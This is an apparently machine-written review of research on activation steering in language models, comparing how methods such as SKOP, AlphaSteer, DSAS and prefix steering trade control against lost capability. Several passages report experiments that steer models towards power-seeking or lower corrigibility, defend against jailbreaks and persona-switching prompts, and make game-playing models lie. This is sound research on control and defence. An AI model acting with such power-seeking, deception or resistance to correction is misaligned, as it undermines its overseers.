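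Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method has to treat directions with little variation as unused. Counting more directions as unused gives W more directions to use, but the edit then changes activations more on ordinary prompts. Sheng and colleagues report that three models refused more harmful requests, with ordinary performance largely intact. The trade-off returned when they counted more directions as unused or built the null space from fewer ordinary prompts.

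The idea also works on models that take images as well as text. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the safety training of one such model, MiniGPT-4, by over 15% on average. The model's performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

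AlphaSteer did less well on a different task. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used it to reduce toxic language and found that their own method gave a better trade-off. They point out that the number of entries in D is the square of the activation's length, which is about 17 million per layer for a model with 4,096 numbers per token. A matrix that large can overfit when there are few examples. The comparison favours their method, which they designed for this task, over AlphaSteer, which was designed for refusals, but their concern about small samples is consistent with what Sheng and colleagues saw when they used fewer ordinary prompts.

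AlphaSteer is good evidence that making a model refuse more harmful requests need not make it worse at arithmetic. This is partly because harmful requests and arithmetic problems are easy to tell apart. Someone who wants a model to be cheerful while it does arithmetic can't use an edit that has no effect on arithmetic problems.

### How steering moves attention

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik studied steering inside the attention layers for this harder case, where the behaviour has to appear during the work itself.

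An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q. It also has a key, k, for each token in the context, and gives token j the score

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, in the same way as a model turns logits into probabilities, and uses the weights to average information from the tokens.

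Query steering adds a vector to the query, q′ = q + αv. Each score then becomes

sⱼ′ = sⱼ + α v · kⱼ / √d

Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter. For two tokens a and b, the gap between their scores changes by

α v · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

Attention weights are sensitive to such changes. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the numbers in a maths problem and 20% to everything else, and steering narrows the gap between the two groups' attention scores by 1. The ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, so the numbers now get about 60% of the attention.

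The team found that attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens, with fewer than 30 receiving 80% of it in contexts of about 250 tokens. The team calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking at a strength of 4, attention on the focus tokens fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of measured cases, where each case is one attention head at one generation step.

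One maths problem gives the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't work out the answer because the cost of the pizza was missing. At a strength of 5, its replies wrongly stated that information was missing for 11 of 100 maths problems, compared with none for the unsteered model.

### Why the obvious repair fails

If the damage comes from shifts in attention, one could remove every part of the steering vector v that causes them. This means making v perpendicular to all the differences between keys, much as AlphaSteer keeps its edit away from ordinary activations.

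It restored capability but also removed most of the steering. Taking out the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness.

Part of this result is true by definition. A change to the query can affect the model only by changing the attention weights, so a vector that changes none of them has no effect. The experiment also shows that the conflict starts early. The directions in which keys differ most are also the ones that steering depends on, so there was no large harmless region to move the vector into. This is the best evidence in the paper that the conflict between efficacy and capability is real, at least for edits to the query.

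### Removing only the harmful part

The SKOP method protects only the division of attention between focus tokens and tail tokens. Attention can still move between tokens within each group.

To find the harmful directions, the team ran the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instruction following, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. For each head, they averaged over pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b to get

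Σ = average of (kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ

The expected squared change in the gap between a focus token and a tail token is then α² vᵀΣv / d. To shrink it, SKOP takes the leading eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions that contribute most to it, and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. It keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the total and subtracts that part of the steering vector:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

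The team applied this correction only to the 20% of heads where steering disturbed the division most for its size. The other heads kept their original vectors.

The team steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness through those riskiest heads alone, using the whole steering vector, the part SKOP keeps or the part it removes. They measured capability as the average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Vector used | Truthfulness gained | Capability lost |
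|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 8.4 | 29.1 |
| Part SKOP keeps | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Part SKOP removes | 1.7 | 18.4 |
| Removed part, rescaled to the length of the kept part | 6.2 | 44.7 |

The kept part produced 88% of the gain and 21% of the loss. If the damage were random noise, as Wolf and colleagues assume, two vectors of the same length should do about the same harm, but the removed part did seven times as much harm as the kept part.

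Removing part of a vector shortens it, and a shorter vector usually does less damage. To check whether this explained SKOP's advantage, the team steered all heads and shrank the vectors on the risky ones to the length they have under SKOP, without changing their direction. Truthfulness was almost the same, at 64.5 against SKOP's 64.1, but capability was 36.4 against 62.6, so SKOP's advantage came from changing the vectors' direction.

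Some conflict remains even after the correction. On Gemma 9B, the team varied how many directions they removed from each head while steering towards power-seeking:

| Directions removed | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 1.62 | 57.0 |
| None | 2.61 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 43.6 |
| 44 (the usual setting) | 2.25 | 50.0 |
| 180 | 2.09 | 50.6 |

Removing two directions recovered 70% of the lost capability and kept 88% of the gain in power-seeking. After that, each further improvement in capability took away more of the behaviour. At the usual setting, SKOP kept only 64% of the gain. The paper's main comparison on Gemma is more favourable to SKOP, but it lists plain query steering's power-seeking score as 1.93 instead of 2.61, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

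### The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B

The team compared SKOP with seven other steering methods and with LoRA. Three of the seven were CAA, ITI and plain query steering. Of the other four, Comm Steer adds a vector to the input of each attention layer, Angular Steering rotates activations towards the behaviour, and CAST and SADI adapt the edit to the prompt. A judge scored power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility from 1 to 4. The TruthfulQA score measures whether answers are both true and informative, and IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions.

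| Method | TruthfulQA | Corrigibility | Wealth | Power | GSM8K | HellaSwag | ARC | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 2.68 | 1.89 | 2.31 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 16.8 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 2.79 | 2.10 | 2.49 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| ITI | 66.8 | 2.60 | 2.14 | 2.59 | 20.6 | 45.2 | 29.1 | 10.5 |
| Plain query steering | 66.1 | 3.22 | 2.06 | 2.55 | 22.5 | 38.3 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
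| Comm Steer | 81.6 | 3.01 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 10.2 | 35.5 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Angular Steering | 56.9 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 18.2 |
| SADI | 75.9 | 2.49 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 48.8 | 15.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 3.19 | 2.10 | 2.51 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

Each capability figure is an average over the four steering targets. Plain query steering lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 22.5%, while SKOP lowered it to 66.6%. The two methods had nearly identical TruthfulQA scores. Averaged over the four capability tests, plain query steering lost 33 points and SKOP lost 4, so most of plain query steering's loss was avoidable.

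SKOP's effectiveness doesn't depend on the judge, either. When the models only had to choose between a true and a false answer, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 72.0% to 84.4% with plain query steering and to 84.2% with SKOP.

LoRA was less effective here than SKOP on all four targets and lost much more capability. Wolf and colleagues thought that training the weights might preserve capability better than steering does. Whether it does evidently depends on the training, since this comparison used one standard LoRA set-up, trained on a small set of contrasting examples.

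### Was the comparison fair?

For each method, the team chose the strength that gave the highest steering score, then kept that strength for the capability tests. This exaggerates the other methods' capability losses, because a user who cared about capability would choose a weaker setting.

For plain query steering, the paper mostly answers this objection. The team tried a range of strengths on all four targets. Capability fell steeply as plain steering got stronger, close to zero for wealth-seeking and corrigibility, but stayed fairly stable with SKOP. They also tested both methods at a strength of 5 on the same 100 GSM8K problems and scored the replies for accuracy and for power-seeking:

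| | Accuracy | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 75% | 1.15 |
| Plain query steering | 53% | 2.50 |
| SKOP | 70% | 2.43 |

The two methods have nearly equal efficacy here, measured on the same replies as accuracy, so SKOP isn't preserving capability by turning off steering during maths problems. The 17-point accuracy gap between the methods is probably real, but the 5-point gap between SKOP and the unsteered model could be chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

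The team didn't publish such a sweep for the other methods. In the table, SKOP averaged 2.60 over the three behaviours that the judge scored, while CAA, ITI, SADI, Angular Steering and CAST averaged between 2.08 and 2.46. Those five were already at their best strengths, so steering more gently wouldn't have brought them up to SKOP's average. SKOP's high average is largely due to corrigibility, though, and SADI beat SKOP on both power-seeking and wealth-seeking.

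Comm Steer's average of 2.72 was higher than SKOP's, and Comm Steer, CAA and SADI all scored 10 to 16 points higher than SKOP on TruthfulQA. Comparing the methods at equal efficacy would mean weakening these three until they matched SKOP, and nobody knows how much capability they would then lose. SADI is SKOP's closest rival, with a score of 75.9 on TruthfulQA while still reaching 58.6% accuracy on GSM8K. A user who needs that much truthfulness can't get it from SKOP at the setting in the table.

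The team applied steering at every layer, and at every head for methods that edit heads, to treat all methods alike, but this also put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. CAA normally edits a single layer, and Raj, using it that way, could often keep the loss on each of three tests within 3 points. With CAA at every layer, ARC accuracy fell to 25.0%, about chance. The table shows that most methods ruin the model when applied everywhere at full strength, but not that they must always do so.

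SKOP had an advantage too, because a quarter of its calibration examples came from GSM8K, one of the four capability tests. When the team calibrated it on a single kind of material instead, average capability fell from 55.5 to 52.4 with instruction data, 51.1 with maths, 47.8 with everyday reasoning and 42.7 with reading comprehension. Plain steering scored 26.6. SKOP therefore works without examples of the test material, but with reading comprehension data alone it recovered only about half of the capability lost to plain steering.

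### Finding a fact in a long text

If steering draws attention away from the few tokens that matter, the harm should be worst in long texts, where many more tokens can draw attention instead. The team hid a fact in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and asked Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it, while steering the model to put its whole reply in quotation marks.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
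|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the fact: unsteered | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Retrieved the fact: plain query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Retrieved the fact: Comm Steer | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |
| Retrieved the fact: SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| Used quotation marks: plain query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Used quotation marks: Comm Steer | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% |
| Used quotation marks: SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

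At 1,000 tokens, steering did almost no harm to retrieval, and SKOP was slightly worse than the other two methods at producing quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, SKOP dominated both methods, though it still lost almost 10 points of retrieval. A short capability test could therefore miss most of the damage from query steering.

The test covers one model and one simple format. It also doesn't compare the three methods with prompting, which would have been easy to add because the team made the steering vector from an instruction to use quotation marks. Giving the model that instruction directly might have worked better than any of the three methods.

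SKOP applies only to edits of the query, where the whole effect passes through the attention scores. Most steering in the literature edits the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and everything computed from them, and no single term accounts for the damage.

### Direction and length

For edits to the residual stream, some of the damage depends on how long the activation is after the edit. Adding a vector usually does two things to an activation, turning it towards the concept and making it longer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two. Their most general edit is

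h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

- r is the original length, or norm, of the activation.
- s is the direction of the concept, and w is the direction of the rest of the activation, at right angles to s. Both have length 1.
- γ sets the angle. At 0 the activation is at right angles to the concept, and at 1 it points straight along it.
- β sets the length, with 1 leaving it unchanged.

Some recent methods rotate activations without changing their length, on the theory that an activation's direction encodes concepts and that keeping its length constant protects the quality of the generated text. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

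Tests supported the first half of the claim. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a classifier for the sentiment of film reviews was right 92.5% of the time with the full activations, 92.4% with only their direction and 53.4% with only their length.

The second half failed when steering was strong. At γ = 0.7, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target tasks varied by no more than about 2.5 points across the lengths tested. Steering can raise this perplexity by working as intended, but that can't explain the difference here, because the angle and the effect on the task were about the same. The best length may be greater still, since 20% was the largest increase tested and always gave the lowest perplexity at that angle.

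Plain addition lengthens activations. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept vector, adding enough of the vector to reach a cosine similarity of γ makes the activation longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²). The increase is 5% at γ = 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva compared addition with rotation at a fixed length, which was meant to be a refinement, and chose the amount to add separately for each token so that both methods reached exactly the same angle. At high γ, addition did much less damage to perplexity and MMLU accuracy than rotation did.

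Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept crowds out other information if an activation's length can't grow. This explanation may be incomplete, because models such as Llama rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the next layer receives the same mixture of the concept and other information whatever the length. A longer activation makes the later layers' additions relatively smaller, which might explain why the text stays stable.

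However, restoring the original length after the edit made little difference to behaviour or perplexity when all tokens were edited with one fixed strength, which is how most people use CAA. All of the experiments edited a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. They show that two edits with the same effect on behaviour can do very different amounts of damage, but they don't yet give a rule for choosing the length.

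### The part of a vector that weakens safety

Goyal and Daumé found that steering could make models less safe even when it left MMLU scores unchanged. That loss, too, seems to come largely from one part of the vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a search for the component of a steering vector that most weakens a model's safety training. The search requires that the intended behaviour survive and that the model not start refusing many more harmless requests.

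The search found a single direction whose removal from the steering vector restored much of the lost safety, with little effect on the intended behaviour or on usefulness. This also held for types of misuse not used in the search. As with SKOP, the harmful part of the vector contributed little to the intended behaviour.

*OPIUM* introduces a method that computes a new steering vector instead of removing a direction from the original. The new vector has to produce the same activations in later layers as the original on prompts where the original works well, and match a safer reference on prompts where the original causes problems. This gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than either the original vector or removing a direction, so the trade-off that remains after removing a direction may still be larger than necessary.

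## Changing when, where and how strongly to steer

SKOP reduces the damage from steering by changing the steering vector. Other methods keep the vector but apply it to fewer prompts or fewer tokens, or vary its strength from token to token. Some of these make each edit less harmful. Others mainly make edits rarer, and an average capability score can't tell the two apart:

average loss = share of test prompts steered × loss on a steered prompt

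Suppose, as a made-up example, that steering lowers accuracy by 20 points on every prompt it is applied to. A gate that steers only 5% of ordinary prompts cuts the average loss across them to 1 point, although the loss on each steered prompt is still 20 points. This helps someone who wants to suppress toxic replies and leave everything else alone, but not someone who wants the behaviour on every prompt.

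### Steering only some inputs

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2025) introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST. The method compares the model's activations with a stored direction for a condition, such as a harmful request, and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold.

DSAS, the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, replaces this yes-or-no decision with a sliding one for each token:

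h′ = (1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv

A small classifier at each layer, trained here on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless "control" sentences, outputs the gate g, a number from 0 to 1. The gate estimates how much the token's activation resembles activations from toxic sentences. It can also scale other kinds of edit.

The team compared the methods within a shared loss budget. For each method, they took the setting with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. These are the toxicity scores, in per cent:

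| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

At the chosen settings, CAA had the same MMLU accuracy, to within 0.2 points, with and without DSAS, so DSAS lowered toxicity at matched capability on all three models. The comparison with CAST is more mixed. On the 7B model, CAA with DSAS had lower toxicity than CAST, but its MMLU accuracy was 73.0%, against 74.3% for CAST and 74.2% for the unsteered model. On Gemma, CAST reduced toxicity much less than plain CAA but lost almost no capability, which suggests that it intervened rarely or weakly. The team chose the settings using the same scores that it reports, so all the figures probably make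 the methods look slightly better than they are.

Both capability tests use ordinary text, where the gate should stay mostly shut, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the text when the gate opens. One of the paper's demonstrations covers that case by steering a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. With plain CAA, a story beginning "Once upon a time" turned into talk of computer code, while with DSAS it stayed a normal story about an old man. When the prompt was about what a monkey loves eating, however, CAA with DSAS avoided bananas but produced nonsense about a monkey that eats numbers and lives in a text file.

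Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, come closest to isolating the effect of a gate. They added the same gate to four methods for steering Llama 3.1 8B to be more truthful. The gate weakens steering when a prompt's activation is far from the examples of untruthfulness used to build the steering vector. With the gate, all four methods scored close to the unsteered model on GSM8K and MMLU, regardless of how much they lowered those scores without it.

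Scores on TruthfulQA, calculated as the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS, the paper's own method, fell from 68.1 to 63.6, keeping about four-fifths of its gain over the unsteered model's 43.0. Its lead over the next best gated method shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9. Much of the difference between steering methods on unrelated tests may therefore come from how often they intervene when steering isn't needed.

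A trade-off remains on the questions where steering stays active. Without the common gate, COBRAS raised the share of truthful answers from 45.1% to 82.8% but lowered the share of informative ones from 97.6% to 84.9%. *Inference-Time Intervention* reported the same trade-off in 2023. No gate can remove it, because both scores come from the same answers.

### Editing only activations outside a normal range

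A gate can also work along the steering direction itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu and colleagues find a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. Their method, activation capping, acts only when an activation has drifted too far from the assistant end:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

Here v has length 1, h·v measures how far the activation h lies along v, and τ is the edge of the normal range. The method leaves an activation inside the range unchanged and moves one outside it to the edge. Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful replies to prompts that try to talk the model into another character, with capability scores largely unchanged. That is plausible for an edit that leaves most activations unchanged. However, the method can only keep a model near its usual behaviour, so it can't strengthen a behaviour beyond the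 normal range.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, test two methods that are similar to capping but push harder. They gave models system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Both methods edit only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary between the two kinds of text. The target method moves each of these tokens to a fixed point on the good side. The mirror method moves each one in proportion to its distance d from the boundary, adding 2αd. At α = 0.5 this would bring the token exactly to the boundary, as capping does, but the best setting for honesty was α = 4, which takes it 7d past the boundary.

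These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Honesty, compassion and coherence run from 0 to 100.

| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 66 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

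MMLU is a fair test here because Herbster and colleagues chose the settings based only on the behaviour and coherence. But the methods weren't equally effective. Under honesty steering, the mirror method lost only 3 points of MMLU accuracy, against 13 for fixed addition, but it also raised honesty by less, 38 points against 51. Weaker fixed addition would have lost less accuracy too. Compassion steering on Qwen3.6-27B is better evidence for selective steering, because the target and mirror methods scored 77 and 78, against 71 for fixed addition, and also preserved capability better.

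The target method's 16-point loss shows how such a gate can fail. On Llama, ordinary exam questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered on them as if they were lies. A boundary learned from honest and dishonest text won't necessarily put unrelated text on the honest side. DSAS includes control sentences to try to prevent this.

The same loss complicates the paper's result from a version of the game Among Us, in which two language models play impostors who must lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduced capability. Their own MMLU result contradicts this for the target method, so the impostors steered that way may have lost partly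 because they played worse.

Researchers can also narrow the edit within a layer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that the output of a whole attention head or other block mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful features, so steering all of it disturbs more than necessary.

### Learning the strength from prompts

A prompt changes the activations of some tokens a lot and barely changes others, while standard steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. *Steer Like the LLM*, by Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte, treats prompting as a complicated form of activation steering and tries to copy it. Their method uses each token's activation to estimate how strongly to steer at that position, and it learns to do this by imitating what a prompt does inside the model.

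In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the strongest version, A-PSR, lost far less relevance than RePS at nearly the same efficacy, though its side effects were larger than the prompt's. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from varying the strength, because A-PSR and RePS also learn from different signals.

### How one edited token can stand in for a prompt

A prompt also differs from most steering in its timing, because it enters the context once and the model then writes its reply without further intervention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering can work this way too.

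They start with a single attention head. The head gives each token j in the context a positive weight aⱼ, which depends on the token's key, and averages the tokens' values vⱼ:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Adding a prompt token p puts one more term in each sum. To get the same output without the extra token, one can edit the last existing token, t, so that it does the work of both:

new weight = aₜ + aₚ

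new value = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

Suppose t has weight 1 and value 2, and p has weight 3 and value 6. The edited token then needs weight 4 and value 5, so that it adds 20 to the top sum and 4 to the bottom one, exactly as t and p do together.

One vector has to change both the token's value and its weight. Zhu and Zhu first choose a vector that gives the right value, then add a multiple of a direction that changes the token's weight but not its value. Their theorem assumes that such a direction exists.

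The match is guaranteed to be exact only for one attention head and one state of the token doing the reading. If that state changes, the match stays exact as long as the head's query moves at right angles to one or two particular directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the distance the query moves along them. Longer prompts and steering more tokens both add more such directions, and both increased the errors in tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

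A real layer has many heads, and each may need a different edit. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case where a steering vector can match the prompt's effect on either head, but no single vector can match it on both. They don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that they aren't, by showing that almost surely no prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates.

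The theory also relates one strong edit to many weak ones. If steering adds λr at several positions, adding βr at just one of them, j, has about the same effect on the head when

β = λ × (total attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on j)

If a position gets a quarter of the attention, steering it alone takes four times the strength to match the attention output of steering every position. On OLMo 3 7B, dividing by the share of attention in this way gave the closest match among the strengths tested. But matching that output could also reproduce the damage from full steering, so Zhu and Zhu chose strengths for their main experiments by testing them.

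### Prefix Steering against full steering and prompting

Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops. Zhu and Zhu compared one-token and five-token versions with full steering, which continues to the end of the reply. They tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, using two kinds of edit. One was plain addition, and the other was COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle with the steering vector while disturbing other features as little as possible.

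| Task | What counts as success | Capability test | Prompting compared with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No real help with a harmful request | MMLU-Pro | Weaker control |
| Sentiment | A clearly positive reply | MMLU-Pro | Performs well |
| Politeness | A clearly courteous reply | MMLU-Pro | Performs well |
| Boxed answer | Final answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500 | Performs well |
| Plain answer | Final answer in plain text | MATH-500 | Weaker control |

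MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Across the models and tasks, editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more capability, though full steering sometimes gave stronger control. On OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short prefix made the model somewhat safer but lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy further. Making full steering stronger also reduced accuracy a lot and added little safety.

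The formatting tasks provide the most convincing evidence. The model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens before it answers, so the edit has to influence the format of text that comes much later. Zhu and Zhu also measured format and accuracy on the same 400 held-out problems, so Prefix Steering can't have preserved accuracy as a gate would, by switching off during maths.

It is less clear how the influence lasts. In one safety example, the edit makes the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal mostly follows from that word. That explanation fits formatting less well, because pages of ordinary algebra separate the edit from the answer. The model can still attend to the edited token throughout, and this may sustain the effect. Restoring that token's original activations after the first word of the reply would test this.

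Herbster and colleagues found independent evidence that steering works better when it includes the prompt. Honesty in Llama 3.3 70B reached 75 when they steered with fixed addition at every token, but only 38 when they steered just the tokens of the reply. Their system prompt told the model to lie, so editing the prompt's activations may have weakened that instruction before the model began to answer. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* trains vectors to act only on prompt tokens, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the reply.

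Full steering may be better than it looks in Zhu and Zhu's comparison, though. For plain addition, they tried vectors 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times as long as the average activation. The best strength for full steering could easily lie between 0.1 and 1, where they didn't test. A single edit is probably less sensitive to such gaps, since its effect doesn't accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

They then picked the layer and strength with the most control among settings that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. This allows a large loss, since a model that scores 50% could fall to 40%. They also chose these settings using only 50 examples, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 points. The short prefixes also had the better frontier in the full curves for OLMo 3 7B, which depend less on this choice.

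Zhu and Zhu also compared short prefixes with five other schedules on the 7B model. One kept the strength constant and two let it fade. The other two set it at each token, one by how much steering would change the next word and the other by how weakly a classifier detected the behaviour. Several schedules achieved more control than the short prefixes, but none consistently beat them on both control and capability. The two token-by-token schedules used constants from their original papers, which may not suit this model.

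The comparison with prompting is the least even. Steering by plain addition used the best of 36 combinations of layer and strength, while prompting used one short instruction per task. The safety instruction was "Respond safely. Refuse harmful requests and do not provide harmful assistance." A better prompt might close the gap. The safety test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that had become too ready to refuse would not score any lower.

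Steering's advantage on the plain-answer task is more interesting. Models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that the instruction to use plain text has to overcome this tendency. They made the steering vector by subtracting activations without that instruction from activations with it, so the vector is roughly the instruction's effect, which steering can amplify. Steering may be most useful where a model interprets an instruction correctly but follows it too weakly.

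### Steering a robot arm with feedback

Steering can be tested on robots without anyone having to judge text. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steer OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. They want the arm to move higher or faster and still finish its task.

The older method sets ten neurons related to motion to a constant value throughout the task. Babu and colleagues instead measure the arm's height or speed at each step, subtract it from a target to get an error eₜ, and set the strength from that:

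αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

They used a standard feedback controller, like a thermostat that heats harder the colder the room is, and kept αₜ between 0 and 20. They also trained a second controller by trial and error, rewarding it for the behaviour and for completing the task.

On a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, the unsteered robot completed 71.4% of its tasks. Steering with the constant set to 20 reduced this to 27.4% for height and 1.8% for speed. With the trained controller, the robot completed 73.9% for height and 76.1% for speed. But the controller preserved task success mostly by not steering, so these scores don't show a better trade-off between control and capability. The arm's average speed was 14.2 cm per second both with the controller and without steering, and its average height hardly changed.

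Results on BridgeData, a second set of tasks, are better. The height score combines how far above a threshold the arm stays and for how long.

| | Height score | Tasks completed | Average speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2 | 40.0% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Constant strength of 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| Feedback controller | 47.3 | 46.0% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Trained controller | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

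For height, both controllers steered as effectively as the constant setting, and their task completion rates were over 30 points higher, so most of the constant setting's damage was avoidable. For speed, the trained controller achieved only about half of the constant setting's gain. The BridgeData comparison also didn't include a weaker constant setting, and on LIBERO weaker constant settings usually did far less damage.

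Babu and colleagues trained one controller per task and rewarded it for completing that task, so it may succeed more often than the unsteered robot simply because of that training. The plain feedback controller had no such reward, so its height result is cleaner evidence.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

The remaining approach changes the model's weights so that steering does less harm. Stickland and colleagues proposed an early version, KL-then-steer, in 2024. They first train the model so that steering has little effect on its output probabilities for harmless prompts, and then steer the trained model all the time. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original model and was nearly as helpful as the original on harmless requests.

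This resembles a gate, except that the model learns where the steering vector should have no effect. Like a gate, it protects only the kinds of prompt that the researchers included.

Fine-tuning a model on flawed data can make it more malicious, flattering or prone to invent facts. One remedy is to steer against the trait whenever the fine-tuned model runs. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an alternative, preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. The researchers then remove the vector, and the model runs unsteered.

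They report that this limited the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering afterwards did. The result is useful to anyone about to fine-tune a model, but it doesn't improve the trade-off for steering at run time, because the finished model isn't steered. The method also requires knowing which trait to guard against before training begins. Someone who discovers the problem in a finished model must either retrain it or steer it and accept any loss of capability.
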